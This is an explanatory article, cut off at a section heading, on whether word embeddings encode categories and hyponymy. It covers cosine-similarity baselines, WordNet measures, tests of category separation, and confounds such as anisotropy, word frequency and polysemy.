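# Do Word Embeddings Encode Categories? Cosine Similarity, Partial Orthogonality and Hyponymy

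## What are word embeddings, and what does it mean for one word to be a kind of another?

A word embedding is a vector, or list of real numbers, that represents a word. Programs learn these vectors from large bodies of text, usually with a few hundred to a few thousand numbers per word, and most language software now uses them. Nobody writes the meaning of "eagle" into its vector by hand, so what the numbers contain is an open question. One way to find out is to compare the geometry of the vectors (their lengths and the angles between them) with what people already know about the words, such as that an eagle is a bird and a bird is an animal.

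### Where the vectors come from

Word embeddings build on an idea from 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed describing a word's meaning by its distribution, the surroundings in which it occurs. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) quotes his example of "oculist" and "lawyer". The two words share some surroundings but not others, and this difference corresponds roughly to their difference in meaning. Harris did not work out which differences in surroundings would go with which relations of meaning, such as "is a kind of", and researchers are still studying this question through experiments.

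The program word2vec, which a team at Google released in 2013, turns Harris's idea into a prediction task. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with the words "the man loves his son". The program takes "loves" as the centre word and looks two words to either side. In the skip-gram version of word2vec, it must then give a high probability to "the", "man", "his" and "son". (The other version works in reverse and predicts the centre word from its neighbours.) Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, define the probability of a neighbour $w_O$ given a centre word $w_I$ as

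$$p(w_O \mid w_I) = \frac{\exp(v'_{w_O} \cdot v_{w_I})}{\sum_{w=1}^{W} \exp(v'_{w} \cdot v_{w_I})}$$

where $W$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. Every word has two vectors, an input vector $v$ for when it is the centre word and an output vector $v'$ for when it is a neighbour. The dot is the inner product, defined below, which for vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. Training adjusts all the vectors, over a very large text, to raise the average logarithm of this probability.

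Suppose that "eagle" and "hawk" both occur near "nest", "wings" and "prey". Training then pushes their input vectors in similar directions, because both must have large inner products with the same output vectors. The procedure uses no category labels, so anything word2vec vectors encode about birds comes from the words that occur near bird words.

### Four kinds of vector

The evidence on categories comes from four kinds of vector, and a result for one kind need not hold for another.

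Static word vectors are the simplest kind of word embedding. Word2vec gives each spelling one vector, whatever the sentence. Its training produces both input and output vectors, but users normally keep only the input ones. FastText, a later program in the same family, also learns vectors for the strings of letters inside a word, so "sparrow" and "sparrows" share some of these vectors.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model trained on images and their captions. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a vector, and another, the text encoder, does the same for text. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. The text can be a single word, so each word again has one vector, though here the images also influence it. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) uses CLIP's text vectors for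 words such as "eggplant" and "zebra".

A language model such as BERT or GPT computes a new vector for a word each time it occurs. "Coach" in "we're going to the airport by coach" has a different vector from "coach" in a report on a football match. This helps with words that have several meanings, but it also means "coach" has no single vector, so an experimenter has to choose sentences or average the vectors from many.

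The last kind of embedding comes from the output end of the same models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It condenses the text so far into a vector $\lambda$ and takes the inner product of $\lambda$ with a fixed vector $\gamma$ for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the same formula that skip-gram uses. The vectors $\gamma$ are called unembedding vectors. They correspond to word2vec's output vectors, and both stay the same from sentence to sentence. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, look for categories such as "animal" in the space of unembedding vectors.

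A rare word that the model splits into pieces has no unembedding vector of its own. Nava and Wyart (2026) therefore keep only nouns that match an entry in the token vocabulary of Gemma 2B, the small Google model they study in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Each of Gemma 2B's vectors has 2,048 numbers.

### Inner products, cosines and chance

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if $a = (3, 4)$, $b = (4, 3)$ and $c = (-4, 3)$, then $a \cdot b = 3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and $a \cdot c = -12 + 12 = 0$.

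Inner products grow with the lengths of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by both lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

All three example vectors have length 5, so $\cos(a,b) = 24/25 = 0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine of $a$ and $c$ is 0, a right angle, and the cosine of $b$ and $c$ is $-7/25 = -0.28$. Doubling $b$ to $(8, 6)$ doubles its inner product with $a$ but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Cosines range from $-1$ (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (same direction).

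A cosine means little until one knows what chance would give, and in many dimensions the answer differs from what a drawing on paper suggests. Suppose that two directions are random and independent, with every direction equally likely. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) contains a short derivation. Turn the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second vector, once that vector has length 1. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

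$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 300$, a common size for word2vec, this is about 0.058. For $d = 2048$ it is about 0.022. About 95 per cent of random pairs then have a cosine between $-0.044$ and $0.044$, so they are within about two and a half degrees of a right angle.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution of the angle $\theta$ between two independent, uniformly random directions in $d$ dimensions. Its density is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$. In the plane, where $d = 2$, all angles are equally likely. As $d$ grows, nearly all the probability concentrates near 90 degrees.

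So nearly right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces. Two unrelated vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space can easily have a cosine of 0.01, so that value is not evidence of structure without a further comparison. A cosine of 0.3 in the same space is more than thirteen standard deviations from zero, which is too far to be explained by random directions.

The baseline of $1/\sqrt{d}$ has two limitations. First, the closest of many pairs will have a cosine above it. By the formulas of Cai and colleagues, the most similar pair among 10,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.12. Second, the baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly over all directions. Real embeddings often cluster on one side of the space, so two unrelated words can have a cosine well above zero. Real vocabularies therefore need their own controls.

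### Hyponyms and hypernyms

In an "is a kind of" pair such as "eagle" and "bird", linguists call the more specific word ("eagle") the hyponym and the more general one ("bird") the hypernym. Two words under the same hypernym, such as "eagle" and "sparrow", are co-hyponyms. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) count x as a hyponym of y if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "an x is a (kind of) y".

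Hyponymy is asymmetric, because an eagle is a kind of bird but a bird is not a kind of eagle. It is also transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, a maple is a plant. The relation of part to whole is less reliably transitive. A house has a door and a door has a handle, but "the house has a handle" sounds wrong. Cosine similarity is neither asymmetric nor transitive. The cosine of "eagle" with "bird" equals that of "bird" with "eagle", and two vectors can each be close to a third without being equally close to each other.

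Whether two words belong to the same category depends on how broad the categories are. "Eagle" and "trout" are both animals, but one is a bird and the other a fish. Anyone comparing word pairs within and between categories has to choose a level of breadth first, and the result may depend on that choice.

A category also differs from its name. The category of birds is a set of words, while the category word "bird" is a single word whose vector reflects the text around it. People write "bird" when they don't know the species or don't care, so its vector need not be in the middle of the vectors for "eagle", "sparrow" and "duck".

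### WordNet

Most researchers who test embeddings against facts of this kind take the facts from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms that each stand for one sense. The word "board" has one sense in the synset {board, plank} and another in {board, committee}. Pointers connect each noun synset to its hypernyms, and the database derives the reverse pointers automatically. Version 3.0 has 117,798 distinct noun strings in 82,115 noun synsets, according to WordNet's *wnstats* page.

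The pointers form chains. Miller and colleagues follow one upward from "canary" through "finch", "passerine", "bird" and "vertebrate" to "animal". In 1993 the nouns formed 25 hierarchies, but they now mostly form one, with "entity" at the top.

The structure is almost a tree, but some words have more than one parent. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to the database for users of a Python toolkit, "dog" has two hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal". Researchers who need a true tree have to drop one of the links. Nava and Wyart keep the parents that place words as deep as possible below the root.

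Path similarity measures how close two senses are in the hierarchy. It equals $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the number of links in the shortest path between them. The shortest path from "dog" to "cat" goes up through "canine" to "carnivore", then down through "feline", so it has four links and the similarity is $1/5 = 0.2$.

Path similarity treats every link as equally long, which is a crude assumption, since the step from "object" to "physical entity" covers far more ground than the step from "canine" to "carnivore". Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed a measure, at first for verbs, that takes depth into account. In the notation of Wn, another Python library for such databases, it is

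$$\frac{2k}{i + j + 2k}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the numbers of links from the two senses up to their lowest common hypernym, and $k$ is the number of synsets from that hypernym to the root, counting both ends. The lowest common hypernym of "dog" and "cat" is "carnivore", which is two links above each. The chain from "carnivore" up to "entity" has twelve synsets, so the Wu-Palmer similarity is $24/(2 + 2 + 24) \approx 0.857$.

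The formula can give different scores to pairs with the same path length because it also depends on depth. "Canine" and "feline" are two links apart, and so are "object" and one sense of "thing", so both pairs have a path similarity of $1/3$. The formula gives 0.92 for "canine" and "feline", and 0.67 for "object" and "thing", which meet at "physical entity", just below the root.

Words with several senses complicate the comparison, because static embeddings assign one vector to each spelling, while WordNet links senses. "Dog" has seven noun senses, including a scoundrel, a sausage and a support for logs in a fireplace. Only about 14 per cent of WordNet's nouns have more than one sense, but as Cao and colleagues point out, most words in use do. In his university lecture course *Advanced Computational Linguistics*, Fong compares "table", which has six noun senses, with "stool", which has four.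 Across the 24 pairs of senses, the lowest common hypernym ranges from "furniture" to "entity". Word2vec gives the two words a single cosine, 0.37. An experimenter must either pick a sense or, as Nava and Wyart do, keep only words that are unambiguous among the candidates.

WordNet still became the standard, for good reasons. Lexicographers made its links by judging meanings, whereas embeddings come from counts of neighbouring words, so agreement between the two is not guaranteed by how they were made. The links are explicit, so a program can quickly collect every word under "vehicle". WordNet also covers a large vocabulary. Miller and colleagues complained that researchers would illustrate a hypothesis with fifty or a hundred words and leave the rest of the vocabulary to the reader, and they built WordNet partly to test such hypotheses on the whole vocabulary.

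WordNet leaves out a lot. It doesn't record degrees of membership, so "robin" and "ostrich" have the same kind of link to "bird", although people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is. It also omits most general knowledge, such as the fact that trees give shade. Its hierarchy doesn't capture association either. *Disambiguating Noun Groupings with Respect to WordNet Senses* (Resnik, 1995) gives the example of doctors and sickness, which are associated but not alike.

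Embeddings are trained on neighbouring words, so they reflect association as well as similarity. In the word2vec vectors that Fong uses, "stool" has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with both "chair" and "uncurled", while the WordNet path similarities are 0.33 and 0.07. One such disagreement is not conclusive, because it could come from a fault in the vectors or from information in them that WordNet lacks.

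### Two tests

The first test is whether cosine similarity separates categories. If it does, the embeddings of two bird names should have a higher cosine than those of a bird name and a vehicle name, and the same pattern should hold across many categories, not only well-chosen ones.

The second test is whether removing the category word's vector makes the members of a category independent of one another. It starts from an intuition of Jiang and colleagues that "eggplant" and "tomato" may be alike only because both are vegetables. To test this, we subtract from each word's vector the part that lies along the vector for "vegetable" and check whether the two remainders are at right angles, a condition called partial orthogonality.

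## How far do cosine similarities within and between categories separate?

To run the first test, an experimenter sorts a list of words into categories and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Some pairs come from a single category ("eagle" and "sparrow") and the rest from two ("eagle" and "truck"). The simplest summary is the difference between the two average cosines. If $P_{\text{in}}$ is the set of pairs within categories and $P_{\text{out}}$ the set of pairs between them, the difference is

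$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P_{\text{in}}}\cos(a,b)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P_{\text{out}}}\cos(a,b)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that two words from the same category are closer on average than two words from different categories. The two distributions of cosines may still overlap heavily, in which case a pair's cosine doesn't reliably show whether its words share a category.

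### A gap in means is not separation

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten categories of ten words each. Each category contains 45 pairs, so 450 of the 4,950 pairs are within categories and 4,500 are between them. Suppose also that the cosines are normally distributed, with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.12 for within-category pairs, and mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.10 for between-category pairs. Then $\Delta = 0.20$.

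The standardised difference compares this gap with the typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)/2}} = \frac{0.20}{0.110} \approx 1.8$$

The area under the curve, or AUC, is easier to interpret. It is the probability that a random within-category pair has a higher cosine than a random between-category pair, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. For two normal distributions it equals

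$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right) = \Phi(1.28) \approx 0.90$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Despite the 90 per cent figure, guessing that every pair with a cosine above 0.40 shares a category would be wrong about half the time. About 66 per cent of the within-category pairs pass that cut-off, which is 298 pairs. Fewer than 7 per cent of the between-category pairs pass, but there are ten times as many of them, so 301 get through. Raising the cut-off to 0.55 would let through 91 within-category pairs and only 6 between-category pairs, but it would miss four fifths of the within-category pairs.

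Adding categories lowers the share of high-similarity pairs that come from the same category. With a hundred categories of ten words, between-category pairs outnumber within-category pairs 110 to 1, and only about 8 per cent of the pairs above 0.40 would share a category, even though the AUC would still be 0.90.

Statistical significance can also mislead. If the gap were 0.02, with the same spreads, a test that treated all 4,950 pairs as independent would put it more than three standard errors from zero, yet the AUC would be 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The pairs also aren't independent, since each word occurs in 99 of them. A shuffled control avoids this problem. The experimenter randomly reassigns the vectors to words many times and checks how often the gap is as large as the real one.

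### Measured overlap

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues plotted such distributions for real vectors in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025). They took word pairs that a standard dataset lists as related in meaning or word form, and compared their cosines with those of random pairs from WordNet. The two distributions were most clearly separated in word2vec, GloVe (another method for learning static vectors), the sentence encoder SBERT and an embedding model from Google's PaLM family. In several other models, including OpenAI's ADA-002 and the small language model OpenELM, the distributions overlapped heavily and even random pairs had high cosines. This is only indirect evidence about categories, because some of the related pairs are not members of the same category.

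Cosine similarities within and between categories can overlap heavily even when the vectors contain the information needed to tell them apart. ADA-002's cosines are all high, but the differences among them are still informative. It got 41 per cent of analogy questions right by the most common method, the best score of all the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested. These questions require a program to add and subtract vectors to find, for example, the word that relates to "Rome" as "France" relates to "Paris".

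For this reason, many researchers look at the order of the cosines instead of their size. To measure neighbour purity, for example, they find the ten words with the highest cosines to each word and count how many share its category. In the invented example, the purity would be roughly 55 per cent, against 9 per cent by chance.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, measured how strongly 384 common nouns cluster by category. They chose 64 nouns from each of six categories: animal, device, food, person, plant and structure. They mainly studied image models, but also tested three recent text embedding models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They put each noun into 96 neutral sentences, averaged the resulting vectors and subtracted the mean vector of the whole vocabulary. In the Qwen3 models, about 71 per cent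 of a noun's ten nearest neighbours shared its category, against 16 per cent by chance, and scores were almost identical across the three sizes.

The controls for spelling are unusually good for this result. Gjølbye and colleagues sorted the nouns into four groups of similar spelling, with 16 words from each category in every group. They also tested a speech encoder on audio of the words and an untrained image network on pictures of the text. These reached 20 and 18 per cent, so the form of the words explains only a small part of the 71 per cent. Even so, about three in ten of the nearest neighbours came from another category, although the six categories are broad and quite distinct.

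### Recovering categories by clustering

A stricter test is to group the vectors with an algorithm that isn't given the categories, then check whether the groups match them. The usual algorithm, k-means, divides the vectors into a fixed number of clusters so that each vector is as near as possible to the centre of its cluster. It uses straight-line distance, but for vectors of length 1, a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity, because $\lVert a-b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$.

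Clustering purity is the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Its flaw is that putting every word in its own cluster gives a purity of 1. Two other scores correct for chance, so a random grouping has an expected score of 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The adjusted Rand index is based on the share of word pairs that are either together in both the clusters and the categories or separate in both. Adjusted mutual information is based on how much information a word's cluster gives about its category.

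The largest comparison is *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,049 items in 34 categories come from psychology experiments in the 1970s, so the standard is human judgement rather than WordNet. Across more than 40 models, the adjusted mutual information averaged about 0.45 with each model's fixed input-token vectors and about 0.55 with vectors from inside the network. The second figure is slightly inflated because Shani and colleagues picked the highest-scoring layer for each model.

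Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern language models. But when Shani and colleagues translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, they found that larger models did better, which they attribute to the smaller amount of training text in those languages.

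By contrast, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA3 line up with categories more clearly than static word embeddings do. The two results may differ because the researchers extracted vectors from language models in different ways, and the extraction method can matter as much as the model.

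The choice of clustering algorithm matters too, and a difference of 0.1 in adjusted Rand index between two studies could easily come from it. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, trained small BERT models on amounts of text comparable to what a child hears, then clustered 68 early-learned words from six categories, such as animals, clothing and vehicles. For a model trained on 100 million words of ordinary text, k-means gave an index of 0.58, while a method that starts from single words and repeatedly merges the nearest groups gave 0.72 on the same vectors. With 10 million words, k-means scored higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.34 for merging.

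The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are, not whether they match a list. For each word, let $a$ be its average distance to the other words in its group and $b$ its average distance to the words of the nearest other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all words. It is near 1 for tight, distant groups and near 0 for groups that touch. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) applies it to word2vec vectors for a constructed language with a deliberately tiny vocabulary. The best scores were 0.26 and 0.27, while a random baseline averaged 0.166 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The structure is therefore far from accidental, at about eight standard deviations above the baseline, but the groups still lie close together. The baseline also shows why a silhouette of 0.26 shouldn't be compared with zero.

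### Which categories stand apart and which run together

An average over categories hides large differences among them. The dataset SEMCAT, which Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, is useful here because it has 6,559 words in 110 categories. They compared each category with the rest of the vocabulary in GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, one coordinate at a time. Their measure was the Bhattacharyya distance. If a coordinate has mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$ for the category's words, and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q^2$ for all other words, the distance is

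$$\frac{1}{4}\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right]+\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

The first term grows when the category is more tightly packed than the vocabulary, and the second grows when the category's centre is further from the vocabulary's centre. The distance summed over all 300 coordinates was largest for metals and smallest for a category called "pirate". Şenel and colleagues say this is because the metals are few and closely related, while the pirate words are scattered.

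Part of this ranking may only reflect category size. Even $n$ random words differ slightly from the whole vocabulary because of sampling error, and if the coordinates are roughly normal, the formula gives them a total of about $75/n$. Twenty random words would therefore score more than four times as high as 91 random words, the number Şenel and colleagues used for their baseline, so a small category should be compared with a random set of the same size.

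SEMCAT also mixes two sorts of category. Some contain kinds of a thing, such as "sciences", which includes astronomy, botany and genetics. Others contain words related to a topic, such as "science" ("atom", "laboratory", "microscope"), "cooking" ("bake", "dough", "oil") and "pirate". A high average over such a dataset would not show that embeddings encode the "is a kind of" relation.

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means to divide the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters without a predefined list of categories. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 with a clear common meaning. Body parts, animals, clothing, family relations and countries each had a cluster. Other clusters mixed categories. One had "vehicle", "laptop", "device", "car" and "smartphone" nearest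 its centre, and another had "orange", "chocolate", "wooden", "purple" and "tomato". The word "beer" was in the food cluster, but capitalised "Beer" was in a cluster with "Blue", "Chocolate" and "Green".

Abstract nouns fared worse. The central words of one cluster were "transformation", "implementation", "reduction", "evaluation" and "inception", which share an ending but little else. Those of another were "problems", "initiatives", "incidents", "restrictions" and "discussions", which are all plurals. Grindrod and Grindrod named these themes by reading the clusters, and people are good at finding a theme in almost any group of words, so their list is more useful as a source of examples than as a measurement.

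Food and drink also overlap in CLIP's text vectors. When Jiang and colleagues removed the direction of the word "food" from the vectors, the cosines among beverage words fell considerably too. WordNet lists "beverage" under both "food" and "liquid", so "coffee" and "bread" are both foods in WordNet. They are a between-category pair only because the experimenter treated food and beverages as separate categories, so the overlap is not necessarily a fault in the embedding.

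### The choice of words and of level

That choice can change the result as much as the choice of model. Another invented example has ten words each for birds, fish, cars and boats. Two words from the same group have an average cosine of 0.45. The average is 0.35 between a bird and a fish or a car and a boat, and 0.20 between an animal and a vehicle. The gap is therefore 0.10 if birds are compared only with fish, and 0.25 if they are compared only with boats. With the spreads of the earlier example, the AUC is 0.74 against fish and 0.95 against boats, though the bird vectors are the same.

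Real vectors show an effect of this kind. Bernardy and Maskharashvili, in *Two experiments for embedding Wordnet hierarchy into vector spaces*, trained a simple classifier on fastText vectors to recognise birds. It was right more than 97 per cent of the time when the other words were random ones such as "democracy" and "hour", but only about 75 per cent of the time when they were all animals. They attribute this partly to the many rare species names in WordNet. Leaving out rare words would probably raise the score, but it would leave too few examples for many categories.

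*Using Embedding Masks for Word Categorization* (Ruseti, Rebedea and Trausan-Matu, 2016) tested a few very large categories, all branches near the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy. It compared each word with the category word rather than with other members. The best cosine cut-off gave 60.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A small neural network reached 83 per cent from the same word2vec vectors, so the vectors contained much category information that cosine similarity did not capture.

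Near-duplicates in a word list can also inflate the similarity within a category. With the largest Qwen3 model, Gjølbye and colleagues found a word's plural or base form among its ten nearest neighbours 87 per cent of the time. A list of animals that includes both "dog" and "dogs" therefore contains some very high cosines that don't measure how similar different animals are. Spelling has a smaller effect. A word that differs by one letter, as "touch" does from "torch", was among the ten nearest in 21 to 26 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent expected by chance.

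### Shared kind or shared topic

Even a clean separation doesn't show why the words in a category are close. Psychologists distinguish taxonomic similarity from thematic relatedness. Coffee and beer are taxonomically similar because both are beverages. Coffee and a mug are thematically related because they play complementary roles in the same scene, though they are different kinds of thing. A standard within-and-between test can't show which relation produces the gap, because most of its between-category pairs, such as "eagle" and "truck", are neither the same kind of thing nor related by topic.

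Ku and Pierrehumbert designed a test that separates shared category from shared topic. For a target word such as "cow", they measured its cosine with a word from the same category (another animal), a thematic partner ("milk") and an unrelated word. In the model trained on 100 million words, the same-category word had a higher cosine than the unrelated word in 86 per cent of trials. It had a higher cosine than the thematic partner in only 57 per cent, where chance is 50, and the average margin was 0.019. The 300 trials used only about 30 different target words, so the standard error of 2.8 percentage points understates the uncertainty. Much of what looks like category structure in this model could be due to shared topic.

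These were small models, and a larger embedding model may lean more towards kind. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, used 659 word pairs that people had rated separately for taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness. They computed rank correlations between these ratings and three measures:

| Measure | Taxonomic similarity | Thematic relatedness |
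|---|---|---|
| Cosine in BERT | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Cosine in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet | 0.62 | −0.37 |

BERT's cosine similarities reflect kind and topic only loosely, and to the same degree. OpenAI's reflect kind more than topic, but still far less closely than WordNet does. In either model, a high cosine similarity alone is therefore poor evidence that two words name the same kind of thing.

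Words can share both a kind and a topic, despite the negative value for WordNet. In *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations*, which uses a different set of pairs, words with higher thematic ratings were more likely to share a category. They also had higher cosines in latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from counts of words in documents. Cats and dogs, for example, are both animals and appear in the same homes and stories. Comparing cosines for such pairs can't show whether the similarity comes from shared kind or shared topic, so an experimenter needs pairs that have one relation without the other.

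## What moves a cosine besides meaning?

Shared topic at least relates to meaning. A cosine also depends on factors that have little to do with meaning, such as a word's frequency, its spelling, and how training happens to arrange the vocabulary. Any of these can create or hide a gap between categories.

### A direction that every vector shares

Researchers call the clustering of embeddings on one side of the space anisotropy. To see its effect, write each word's vector $x_i$ as a mean vector $\mu$, which all words share, plus a part $e_i$ of its own. Suppose for simplicity that the individual parts all have length $s$ and are at right angles to $\mu$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between two of them. Then

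$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2 c_{ij}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,c_{ij}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2}$$

The shared vector $\mu$ raises every cosine towards 1 and multiplies the differences between cosines by $1-\rho$. Suppose $c_{ij}$ averages 0.30 within categories and 0.05 between them, a gap of 0.25. If $\mu$ is as long as the individual parts, the averages become 0.65 and 0.525. If it is three times as long, they become 0.93 and 0.905, and the gap shrinks to 0.025.

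In this idealised case, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so does the AUC. In real vocabularies, some words lie closer to the shared direction than others and have high cosines with almost every other word, which changes the order.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between random words in different sentences. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 through most of the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this high similarity to one to five coordinates per model. When they deleted one of the 768 coordinates from BERT's second-last layer, the recomputed cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. Word2vec and GloVe had no such dominant coordinate, and the average cosine between random words in them was only 0.10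 to 0.13.

Average cosines vary widely among newer models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports averages between 0.01 and 0.13 for the input vectors of five recent language models, and 0.45 for a sixth, very small one. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) reports averages from 0.45 to 0.81 across the vocabulary in four text embedding models. In the model that averages 0.81, the standard deviation is only 0.023, so a cosine of 0.83 is unremarkable. Unembedding vectors can also share a common direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that their average cosine with their own mean is 0.518, which implies an average of at least $0.518^2 \approx 0.27$ between two tokens.

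At least part of the shared direction comes from the training method. Computing skip-gram's full probability formula is slow, so word2vec usually contrasts each real neighbour with a few random words, called negative samples. Mimno and Thompson's *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* showed that early in training the random words outweigh the real neighbour and push the input vectors away from the output vectors, which leaves the input vectors in a narrow cone. More negative samples per neighbour made the vectors lean further towards their mean. For language models, *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points to the optimiser. The updates to all the token vectors add up to zero at each step under plain gradient descent, but not necessarily under Adam, the optimiser most developers use, so the whole vocabulary can drift together.

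Word vectors can be good even when they tend to point in a similar direction, a property called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in the number of dimensions. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), some Llama models did best on probes (small classifiers trained on the vectors) even though their anisotropy grew in the deeper layers.

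### Word frequency

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText vectors on the English Wikipedia and grouped the words by frequency. In all three methods, random pairs of frequent words had higher average cosines than pairs from any other combination of frequency groups. To test whether this was because common words really are closer in meaning, they shuffled the words of Wikipedia at random, which removed any meaningful context, and trained again. Frequent words still had high cosines with one another, and cosines depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

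A category of everyday words, such as body parts, could therefore look tighter than a category of rare ones, such as minerals, in vectors that contain nothing about meaning. In GloVe vectors trained on the real text, words of similar frequency had moderate to high cosines and words of very different frequency had low ones, which makes any category whose members are about equally common look tighter. This distortion can reverse a conclusion. When Valentini and colleagues deleted most of the sentences that contained "he" and retrained GloVe, "war" and "battle" were closer to "she" than to "he".

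In BERT, frequency has the opposite effect and lowers cosines. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences containing the same word, which people had labelled by whether the word meant the same thing in both. For the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54 per cent of the pairs, but a cosine cut-off classed only 25 per cent as the same. Cosines between different words also fell as frequency rose, after an adjustment for how similar people found the words. A likely reason is that a frequent word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence.

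So no single correction can suit both static vectors and BERT. Even within BERT, adding word frequency to a linear model of human similarity ratings raised the variance explained only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later proposal to discount each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this resolves the underestimation of similarity for frequent words.

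### Several senses in one vector

A static embedding has to represent all the senses of a word with one vector. As a simplified model, suppose that the vector for "bat" is a weighted average of two vectors of length 1, one for the animal and one for the sports equipment, at right angles to each other. Suppose also that another animal word has a cosine of 0.5 with the animal sense and 0 with the other. If the senses have equal weight, its cosine with "bat" is

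$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.35$$

If the animal sense has only a fifth of the weight, the cosine drops to 0.12. "Bat" also moves closer to "racket", which raises a between-category cosine. Ambiguity thus narrows the gap between within-category and between-category cosines, so a test on ambiguous words will tend to understate how well the vectors separate senses.

Vectors from running text avoid this averaging, but their cosines still depend on more than meaning. The number of senses and the frequency of a word are closely correlated. Zhou and colleagues found that each alone explained nearly half of the variance in how widely a word's BERT vectors spread, and that the two together explained 58 per cent. The vectors also don't fall neatly into one group per sense. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, though they are hardly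 ambiguous in the way "bat" is. The variety of a word's contexts seems to matter more than its number of dictionary senses, so an experimenter who averages a noun's vectors over many sentences should choose comparable sentences for every noun.

### Spelling and pieces of words

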